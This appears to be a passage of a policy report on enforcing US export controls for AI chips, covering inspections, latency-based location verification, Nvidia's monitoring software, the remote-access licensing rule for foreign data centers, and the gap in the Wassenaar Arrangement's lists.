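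BIS also loses track of some checks. The inspector general's auditors reviewed 642 checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not put a company with a bad result on its watch list. The tracking software sends no reminders, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors. The audit did not cover hedging states, but BIS uses the same software for checks elsewhere, so similar lapses seem likely there.

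### What a sample can find

Because analysts choose risky shipments to check, the results are a poor measure of how common violations are. The State Department runs a similar program for arms exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that a little under a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable. That rate would be alarming in a random sample, but it is less surprising when officials choose cases for their risk.

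Inspectors can draw a conclusion about a whole data center from a random sample of its chips. Suppose an operator has bought 35,000 chips and 1% of them, or 350, are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is about 0.99^300, or 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

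A larger data center makes missing chips harder to find only if they are a smaller share of the total. If 1% of 350,000 chips were missing, a sample of 300 would still have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 350 were missing, or 0.1%, that chance would fall to 26%, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%. A few thousand missing chips would be easier to find, but an operator that took only a few hundred from one of the planned Gulf sites would have a good chance of avoiding detection.

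The 95% also depends on the operator not interfering:

| What the operator of the 35,000 chips does | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Replaces the missing chips with replicas, of which the inspector spots one in ten | 26% |
| Learns the 300 serial numbers in advance and relabels spare chips to fill the gaps | Close to 0% |
| Closes one hall to the inspector and claims that the missing chips are inside | 0% |

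With advance notice, the operator would need to replace only about three missing chips, the average number in a sample of 300. A closed hall is at least a warning sign, and BIS can rate the check as unverified.

Replicas are a problem for inspectors. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that the defendants set up nonworking copies of servers they had already shipped to China. The copies allegedly had manufacturer labels and serial number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, look for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment runs.

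Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be at each site. BIS has records of how many chips exporters have shipped, but not of what each data center holds now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small for the chips its owner bought, but cannot tell that 350 of them are missing.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose choosing a serial number at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chip was in Shanghai would struggle to meet the deadline, and technicians could test whether the chip was genuine. They expect little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. The operators of one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The idea may work less well for newer machines, because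 Nvidia's GB300 puts two Blackwell processors on one board with another processor, and the owner would have to send the whole board.

Video inspections avoid travel, but an operator could feed the inspector AI-generated images. The inspector can make this harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. But even a perfect inspection covers only the sites inspectors check. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear program in the late 1980s partly because it focused on known facilities.

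### How a chip's location can be verified

Location verification works remotely, using the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Nobody without the key can produce the signature, and nobody can reuse an old answer, because the number is new each time.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

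A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometers away, so the chip is not in China. Even a link at the full speed of light, about 50% faster than fiber, would only raise the limit to 900 kilometers.

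A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a Malaysian data center whose traffic takes a roundabout route. Delay can therefore rule out China as a chip's location but cannot by itself confirm it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow down the location by combining delays from several servers.

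A chip's owner can still try to fake its location. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast private connection can make a chip look closer than it is. This works if the verifier converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, but not if the verifier uses the speed of light to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. Someone who took over one of the servers could also fake the timings, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer in its place from another machine.

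An Nvidia official said the company's location verification software was about as accurate as other internet-based services, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. People familiar with the software said it could indicate which country a chip was in. That should be enough to distinguish a chip in Abu Dhabi from one in China, more than 2,000 kilometers away. The software would be less reliable in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, and it probably couldn't detect whether a server had crossed the narrow strait between Malaysia and Singapore, a move that can require a license.

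The method also works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network. Servers in a warehouse or on a truck to the airport cannot reply. Chips in a government data center that is kept off the internet for security cannot reply either, so the verifier would have to visit to distinguish them from stolen ones. Even if a chip replies promptly from Malaysia, a customer in Beijing could be using all of its computing power remotely.

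### Nvidia's software

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 data center chips. The location feature was optional when Nvidia first demonstrated it in 2025, and the company insisted that it was not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. On November 30, 2026, a week after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

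The customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends Nvidia information about the chips. On newer chips, it also collects signed evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software. Nvidia has published the source code and says the program is read-only, meaning it cannot change the customer's settings.

The new requirement leaves large gaps. The 100,000 chips are fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The signed evidence is available for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not for the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases. Researchers have, however, built a basic version of location verification for the H100. A state-owned oil company that runs its own data center would presumably be exempt because it is not a neocloud. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new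 strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia could stop selling to them, but it would lose revenue.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make tracking a legal requirement. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require that covered chips be capable of "location verification" before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

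The bill is due to be part of the final defense package but is not yet law. Eastland describes the current version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which may allow inventory checks in place of location tracking. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted regular on-site audits and, in some cases, an American company's certification that all its chips were accounted for. If the final text is similar, a data center in Riyadh might meet the requirement with a yearly count, without ever connecting its chips to a location server. The requirement also applies before export, so it may not cover chips that are already abroad.

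The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is weaker now that the association's best-known member imposes a similar tool on its own customers. But there is little public evidence of how well the tool works against an owner determined to give it false information.

Buyers have more reason to worry about security and trust. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over whether its chips had "backdoors", hidden ways for outsiders to get in. Nvidia denied that they did, and software experts told Reuters that the company could add location verification without weakening its products. Buyers can inspect Fleet Intelligence's published code, but the software also collects data on power use, temperature and how busy each chip is, none of which is needed to find the chip's location. An Emirati ministry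 might accept proof that its chips are in Abu Dhabi but object to an American company knowing when it uses them most.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He voted for that law but came to regret that it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. The comparison is a fair warning about rules that make American goods hard to buy. But the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects the tracking requirement to make officials more willing to approve sales. If it does, the comparison applies less well.

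### What Malaysia and Singapore enforce

Since July 14, 2025, exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has required a Malaysian permit. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that people must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that someone could misuse the goods. The government acted under the "catch-all" section of its Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on its control list.

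That section is poorly suited to chip smuggling. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, it covers goods that may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction, but a smuggler's customer is more likely to be an internet company. Adding the chips to the regular control list would avoid this problem, and the trade ministry was considering this in 2025.

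The permit rule covers chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it, but not chips that arrive and stay. After the US rule of November 2026, the trade ministry began investigating alleged reexports and said it would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On December 1, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). He has asked the United States for a list of buyers so that customs officers can check whether the chips leave again.

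The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will know who the buyers are from license applications and from the monthly reports on sales to American-owned companies in Malaysia. Its confidentiality rules let senior officials release such information. Sharing some of it with Malaysian customs could help a lot and seems more useful than faulting Malaysia for weak enforcement.

Singapore has long required permits for strategic goods, and its customs officers can inspect cargo and demand documents even when goods are only passing through. It does not enforce export controls that only the United States imposes, so its prosecutors have to rely on laws against false declarations and, as in the Aperia case, fraud. A dealer who lies to Dell about the end user can face up to 20 years in prison for fraud. But a dealer who tells the supplier the truth, or is never asked, may not break any Singaporean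 law by sending the same servers to China.

### Why enforce another country's rule

Malaysia and Singapore have a strong reason to cooperate because they want to keep receiving chips. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to both countries, as well as to Thailand and Indonesia. BIS also considers a government's cooperation when it reviews license applications from the five newly listed countries. BIS reports that several recent US trade agreements require the other country to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement.

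Malaysia has asked data centers to follow the new US rules and avoid the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. But on the day Johari asked for the list of importers, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would not agree to conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips there (Head Topics' *Malaysia asks US for list of Nvidia chip importers*). This is close to what Kuik describes as hedging. The government can present a permit rule as protecting Malaysia's reputation as a trading hub, but turning away China, one of its largest investors, would be much harder to explain.

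Host governments will probably enforce chip export rules most strictly against smugglers, who cause trouble and bring the country little benefit, and least strictly against large Chinese companies that build data centers and employ people. Officials in Washington probably care at least as much about those companies as about smugglers.

### Comparing the methods

| | On-site inspection | Location verification | Host country enforcement |
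|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Missing or fake chips at a known site | Chips that stop replying or reply too slowly | Shipments at ports and airports, and false paperwork |
| How fast | Weeks or months after the loss, if at all | Within about a day, if checks are daily | Before the chips leave, if customs officers pick the right crate |
| Cost | High for each site | Low for each chip | Mostly paid by the host country |
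| Main weakness | Staged visits and too few inspectors | Offline chips and uninstalled servers | Limited by local law and politics |

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a location system would cost under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. The enforcement budget that Kessler requested, $301 million for 669 positions, averages about $450,000 a position. At that rate, $12.5 million a year, the top estimate for a worldwide network, would pay for only about 28 more people at BIS.

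The cheapest sensible arrangement is probably to check every connected chip remotely and inspect in person only those that stop responding. A few unresponsive chips might be broken, but if 2,000 stopped responding in the same week, that would justify sending an inspector to, say, Kuala Lumpur. The inspector would still need permission to enter, and if the chips were already at the airport, only customs officers would have a chance to stop them.

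## Control of remote access to chips in foreign data centers

A data center in Kuala Lumpur can pass every inspection while a company in Shanghai uses its chips remotely. For years BIS treated rented computing power as a service outside its rules. Since November 19, 2026, it has required a license when a foreign data center gives Chinese companies access to more than about 758 H100s or the equivalent. Lawyers question how much of this the 2018 Act allows. BIS will also depend on foreign operators to identify their customers.

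### Renting what a company may not buy

An engineer in Shanghai can upload software and training data to a data center in Indonesia, run the job there and download the result. If the job was to train a model, the result is a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The engineer's company can then run the model on whatever chips it has in China.

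Renting chips gives less secure access than owning them, because the operator can end the contract. But renting avoids the markup and legal risk of smuggled chips, and the operator maintains the machines.

The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips this way, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* summarizes. It rented 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems in Indonesia in a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found INF Tech as a customer. Each system holds 72 B200 processors, so the 32 systems total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the new limit.

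Telepolis mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry was examining reports that a Chinese company had trained language models on Nvidia servers in the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*.

### Why the shipping rules did not clearly apply

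The EAR cover the movement of items, and a customer who rents chips remotely never receives one. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

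The October 2023 rule made it less clear whether export controls covered remote access. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. If an Indonesian company buys a server to rent to a Chinese company, the server could be "for" either one. National Law Review notes that BIS did not expressly apply the phrase to rented computing power.

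BIS now maintains that the phrase always had the wider meaning. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads it to cover cases in which a Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review calls the position retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

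A lot of money could depend on whether INF Tech used more than half of the Indonesian data center. If it did, BIS could treat the original sale as a violation, although the seller could cite BIS's own advice that renting out computing power was not an export.

### What section 744.24 covers

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items with "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. Group D:5 has 22 members. Besides China, Russia and Iran, it includes Cambodia and Burma, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews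 applications case by case.

The limit applies to what the restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese bank without needing a license under this section. But BIS seems to count all such customers together, so two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would put the operator over the limit.

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, but only 334 of the newer B200s. For B300s, each rated at about 54,000 TPP, it takes 223. Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, so four racks stay below the limit and five exceed it.

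A set of 757 H100s, one short of the limit, is a small part of a modern data center but still useful to an AI developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100 in computing power. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s. A developer within the limit could train a model that was impressive two years ago, but probably couldn't keep up with companies that use tens of thousands of newer chips.

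### A Malaysian operator with two sites

Operators cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a tenant across several buildings, because BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers", and a digital link is enough to make facilities count as linked. Morrison Foerster describes such facilities as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a locally owned Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s in Johor and 500 B200s near Kuala Lumpur, and runs them as a single pool. A company from Shenzhen rents some of each:

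| Site | Chips the tenant rents | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 400 H100s | 6,332,800 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 200 B200s | 7,200,000 |
| Both sites | 600 chips | 13,532,800 |

The two sites exceed the 12 million limit when pooled, though each is below it. Neither would reach the limit if the operator ran them as separate businesses with no shared workloads.

If the tenant gives up 50 of the B200s, its total falls to about 11.7 million. If a company in Singapore then rents those 50 chips to train a model for the tenant, the total returns to 13.5 million, because the section also covers computing power that an intermediary uses on a restricted company's behalf. Holland & Knight cites BIS's explanation that such use includes a customer "providing" AI models to a restricted company. Read literally, that explanation could cover a Singaporean software firm that trains a model for its own purposes and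 later sells it to a Chinese buyer.

If the Shenzhen company becomes a customer after November 19, the operator needs a license before providing it more than 12 million TPP, even though no chip moves, because BIS treats the switch to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including a later owner.

The license requirement also affects the operator's suppliers. Because it depends on whom the data center serves, it seems to cover the next delivery of servers even if the operator wants them for a Malaysian hospital. This changes little in Malaysia, where local buyers already need a license under the requirement for the five listed countries. But if an operator in India took on one large Chinese tenant, all its future chip purchases could require a license.

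### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can exceed the limit if they use the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video on TikTok. According to WilmerHale, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman adds that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

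BIS's reason for the exemption is that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also spares some of the region's data centers a large loss of business. But the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see what its tenants compute, so it would have to trust ByteDance or insist on monitoring.

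### What sellers and operators have to find out

A company that sells chips to a foreign data center now has to know something about the data center's own customers:

- It must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers and be able to give this to BIS.
- The screening must cover direct or indirect ownership or control of each customer by people or companies in China or another restricted country.
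- If it ships without a license, it generally has to warn the buyer that a later switch to restricted use needs BIS's permission, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains.

BIS included control as well as ownership to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. A Singaporean start-up whose founder lives in Beijing might have no formal Chinese parent company but still need closer review.

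Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a restricted use includes awareness that one is highly probable, so avoiding the details does not protect a seller. BIS also presumes under Section 744.24 that the seller knows of a restricted use if a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. The seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. A data center with no Chinese customers can therefore lose its supply of chips because its records are poor.

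Many operators will have trouble answering questions about who uses their computing power and for what. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask about a customer's customers or how the customer uses the computing power. A cloud company that rents capacity to a reseller may know only the reseller's name.

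### The February deadline

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS has not defined "significant volume" for this purpose. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP counts.

The operator must have the license, not just a pending application, by that date. BIS took an average of 38 days to process license applications in 2023, so an operator that files after about January 10 risks not having the license in time. These cases are also likely to be harder than average.

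An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat is strangely mild if continuing the service is illegal. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS may have chosen the wording because restricting an operator's future purchases is much easier than proving that a lease signed in 2025 breaks the law.

It is also unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report from November 12 that Chinese AI companies were rushing to reserve capacity abroad before the rule came out. A contract signed that week for servers that arrive in March may not count as a service the data center was already providing.

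### Can BIS regulate a service?

The 2018 Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". This is fairly convincing for new shipments, because the seller is sending a physical server and BIS has long made licenses depend on what the buyer will do with an item.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already in place. To cover an operator that only signs a new tenant, BIS has to count the change of use as an in-country transfer. If that is a transfer, critics can ask why BIS spent years telling cloud companies that their service was not subject to the EAR. BIS could answer that a change of use needs permission only if a rule restricts the new use, and that no rule clearly did so before November. That is a decent answer, but BIS can hardly give it while also maintaining that the 2023 rule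 already covered many of these arrangements.

BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also counts against the view that it can already control remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and two Republicans and two Democrats are sponsoring the Senate version. The Senate has not passed it. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

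The bill would give the rule a much stronger legal basis in the future, but it would not settle what the law was in 2023. Defendants might cite its passage as evidence that BIS had lacked the power until then.

The bill could also help control access to computing power inside the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover because chips in an American data center have never been exported. The section would not stop a Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor from renting others in Virginia. It does apply to American operators' foreign data centers, so Microsoft faces the limit in Malaysia but not in the United States. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would be useful mainly when a provider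 already suspects a customer and is willing to lose its business.

A court may not consider any of this soon. Commerce cited the 2018 Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), and the Act limits judicial review. The question is perhaps most likely to reach a court when BIS tries to fine someone.

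### Enforcing the limit abroad

Even a full count of the chips in a data center would not show who is using them. That information is in the operator's customer list and usage records. BIS's main threat, cutting off new chips, will not work well on an operator that already has the chips it wants and earns most of its income from Chinese tenants.

Tenants can also stay below the limit by using many operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, for a total of 7,500, and none of the ten would need a license under this section if they had no other restricted customers. This arrangement would work well for running a finished model for millions of users but poorly for training one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. If the tenant connected the sites itself, BIS might consider them linked, but the operators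 might not know about the connection.

### Responses since November 16

Critics of China in Washington welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. The company has since required foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring software, which shows where chips are but not who rents them.

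Within hours, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and did not condone companies that use their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Singapore's home affairs ministry also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation of server sales, despite repeated requests.

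Malaysia is trying to keep both its American and Chinese customers. It has asked operators to follow the American rules but refuses to turn away Chinese investors. The week before the rule came out, its trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power records could help reveal that a site has more chips than its operator reported, but not that a tenant is Chinese.

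Both countries could lose a lot of business. The Straits Times suggests that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom and push some buyers toward Chinese technology. It also expects the exemption for American cloud companies to create a two-tier market. The exemption helps those companies only when they buy hardware, since they need the same permission as local operators to serve large Chinese tenants. The damage will depend on how many licenses BIS grants. BIS has published the factors it will weigh for hardware going to the five listed countries, but not the factors for data centers with large Chinese tenants.

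The administration is divided over China's access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for delaying the blacklisting of Megaspeed. On the day the rule came out, President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying the delay might have been meant to avoid a "blowup with China". The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department will handle the applications due by February.

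## What multilateral control regimes cover

The United States wrote its AI chip rules alone. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group of supplier states for dual-use goods, does not include AI chips on its common list, and any of its 42 members, including Russia, can block their addition. China is not a member. The European Union avoided Russia's veto by adding AI chips to its own list in 2025. Of the hedging states that buy chips in large numbers, only India belongs to Wassenaar, so the others have no say in its lists and no duty to follow them.

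### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to one of those countries generally needed the other members' consent, so Washington could veto a French or Japanese sale. The members closed CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved.

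The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, is much looser. Thirty-three states, including Russia, founded it in 1996, and nine have joined since. *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026) describes its purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods. The founding document rules out measures directed against any state or group of states.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain a munitions list with 22 categories and a separate list of dual-use goods and technologies. As a member, the United States has committed to controlling everything on both lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The commitment is political and not backed by a treaty or court. Members decide by consensus, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains, and normally hold their main meeting, the plenary, every December.

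Each government also makes its own licensing decisions. If the United States refuses to license the sale of a listed item, it notifies the other members, but any of them can still approve a sale. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member that approves a sale another has recently refused is supposed to report it within 60 days. So even if Wassenaar listed AI chips, France would have to require a license to export them to Saudi Arabia but could approve every application.

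### Fast computers are on the list, AI chips are not

The Wassenaar list does cover fast computers. Members used to measure them in MTOPS, the unit in the American supercomputer law of 1997. In December 2005 they agreed to switch to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long:

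APP = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × 0.9 for a vector processor, or × 0.3 for any other

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). For a machine with several processors that share memory, APP is the sum of the processors' scores. Hong Kong copies the Wassenaar Arrangement's entries into its law, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's version covers digital computers above 70 WT.

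The American measure, TPP, uses whichever bit length gives a chip its highest score. The difference comes from what the two measures were for. Someone simulating a nuclear explosion needs 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over billions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers, so designers of AI chips have given up 64-bit speed to make room for faster 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia did this very thoroughly in the B300:

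| | Server with eight H200s | Server with eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of each chip | 15,832 | about 54,000 |
| 64-bit speed of all eight, in trillions of operations per second | 536 | about 10 |
| APP, using the 0.3 multiplier | 161 WT | 3 WT |
| Above 70 WT? | Yes | No |

The right multiplier is probably 0.3. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the same definition and requires a vector processor to have registers that hold at least 64 numbers each, while Nvidia's chips work in groups of 32. Even with a multiplier of 0.9, the B300 server would reach only 9 WT. The H200 result depends on whether the eight chips count as sharing memory, which they arguably do because of the fast links between them.

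Wassenaar therefore covers some AI servers by accident, as scientific computers, but misses newer ones that are far better at AI. Its entries for individual chips cover such things as radiation-hardened circuits and fast signal converters, and none is based on how well a chip can train a neural network. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) places AI chips among the entries that only the EU has adopted, rather than those that Wassenaar and similar groups have agreed on.

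American regulations reflect the same gap. BIS controls Wassenaar items for "national security" reasons, but its main license requirement for AI chips is in the section on "regional stability", a reason for control that it can use without other countries' agreement.

### Why the members cannot agree on chips

Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since invading Ukraine in 2022, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, and the other members cannot outvote it. Russia has a practical motive as well as a political one. EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of anything on the EU's dual-use list, which follows Wassenaar's, so accepting a new entry would help lengthen the list of goods Russia cannot buy from the EU.

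China is not a Wassenaar member, so an entry for AI chips would not bind Huawei, the most likely rival supplier. China would also be the obvious main target, which is hard to reconcile with the founding document. The entry would stretch the idea of "destabilising accumulations", which fits tanks better than a bank's servers. Even without Russia, the members would include India, Turkey and South Africa, at least some of which would probably hesitate to join a control aimed at China.

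The results of recent meetings are modest. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members met in Vienna on December 3 and 4, 2025. They updated entries on:

- lasers
- imaging sensors and cameras
- seabed surveying equipment
- parachutes and paragliders
- ceramic composites

They also dropped some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights that no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new entry for computers or chips. South Korea is due to chair the next plenary in December 2026.

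Members can still reach consensus when they want to loosen an old control. For instance, some industrial lasers now need a license only above 2 kilowatts instead of 1, a change that reached the EU list in November 2026. In a September memorandum, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the regimes had made few changes in the previous round, in 2024, because of Russia's behavior.

### The EU's list of its own

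Governments that wanted new controls began adopting them outside Wassenaar. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a growing number of states that turned proposals that Russia had blocked into national law. Because members had discussed the same drafts, they could adopt nearly the same text, so their rules are more uniform than if each state had written its own separately.

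The European Commission can update the EU's common dual-use list quickly, by a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. But its changes have to reflect international commitments, and with Russia blocking Wassenaar there were few new ones. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that member states make the commitments themselves. They did so on May 23, 2025, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", in the words of the regulation. That wording is slightly strained, since Wassenaar had not agreed to the commitments, but it gave the Commission its legal basis.

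The new entries took effect on November 15, 2025, as a "500 series". Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the EU list had never before included items that the international regimes had not agreed on. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, and 4A507 covers computers that contain them. The EU uses the American formula for TPP. The regulation gives two examples of a chip that reaches 6,000, but one of them, at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, reaches only 4,800. That is the American threshold, so the drafters probably raised the number in the rule without updating the example.

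A year later the EU moved closer to the American test. Since November 20, 2026, its list has also covered data center chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Nvidia's older A100 shows what changed:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | On the US list? | On the EU list from November 2025? | On the EU list from November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
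| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,300 | 8.7 | Yes | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No | No |

For a year, a dealer in Frankfurt could export A100s without a license under this entry. The gaming card still doesn't need one because the new band applies only to chips designed for data centers.

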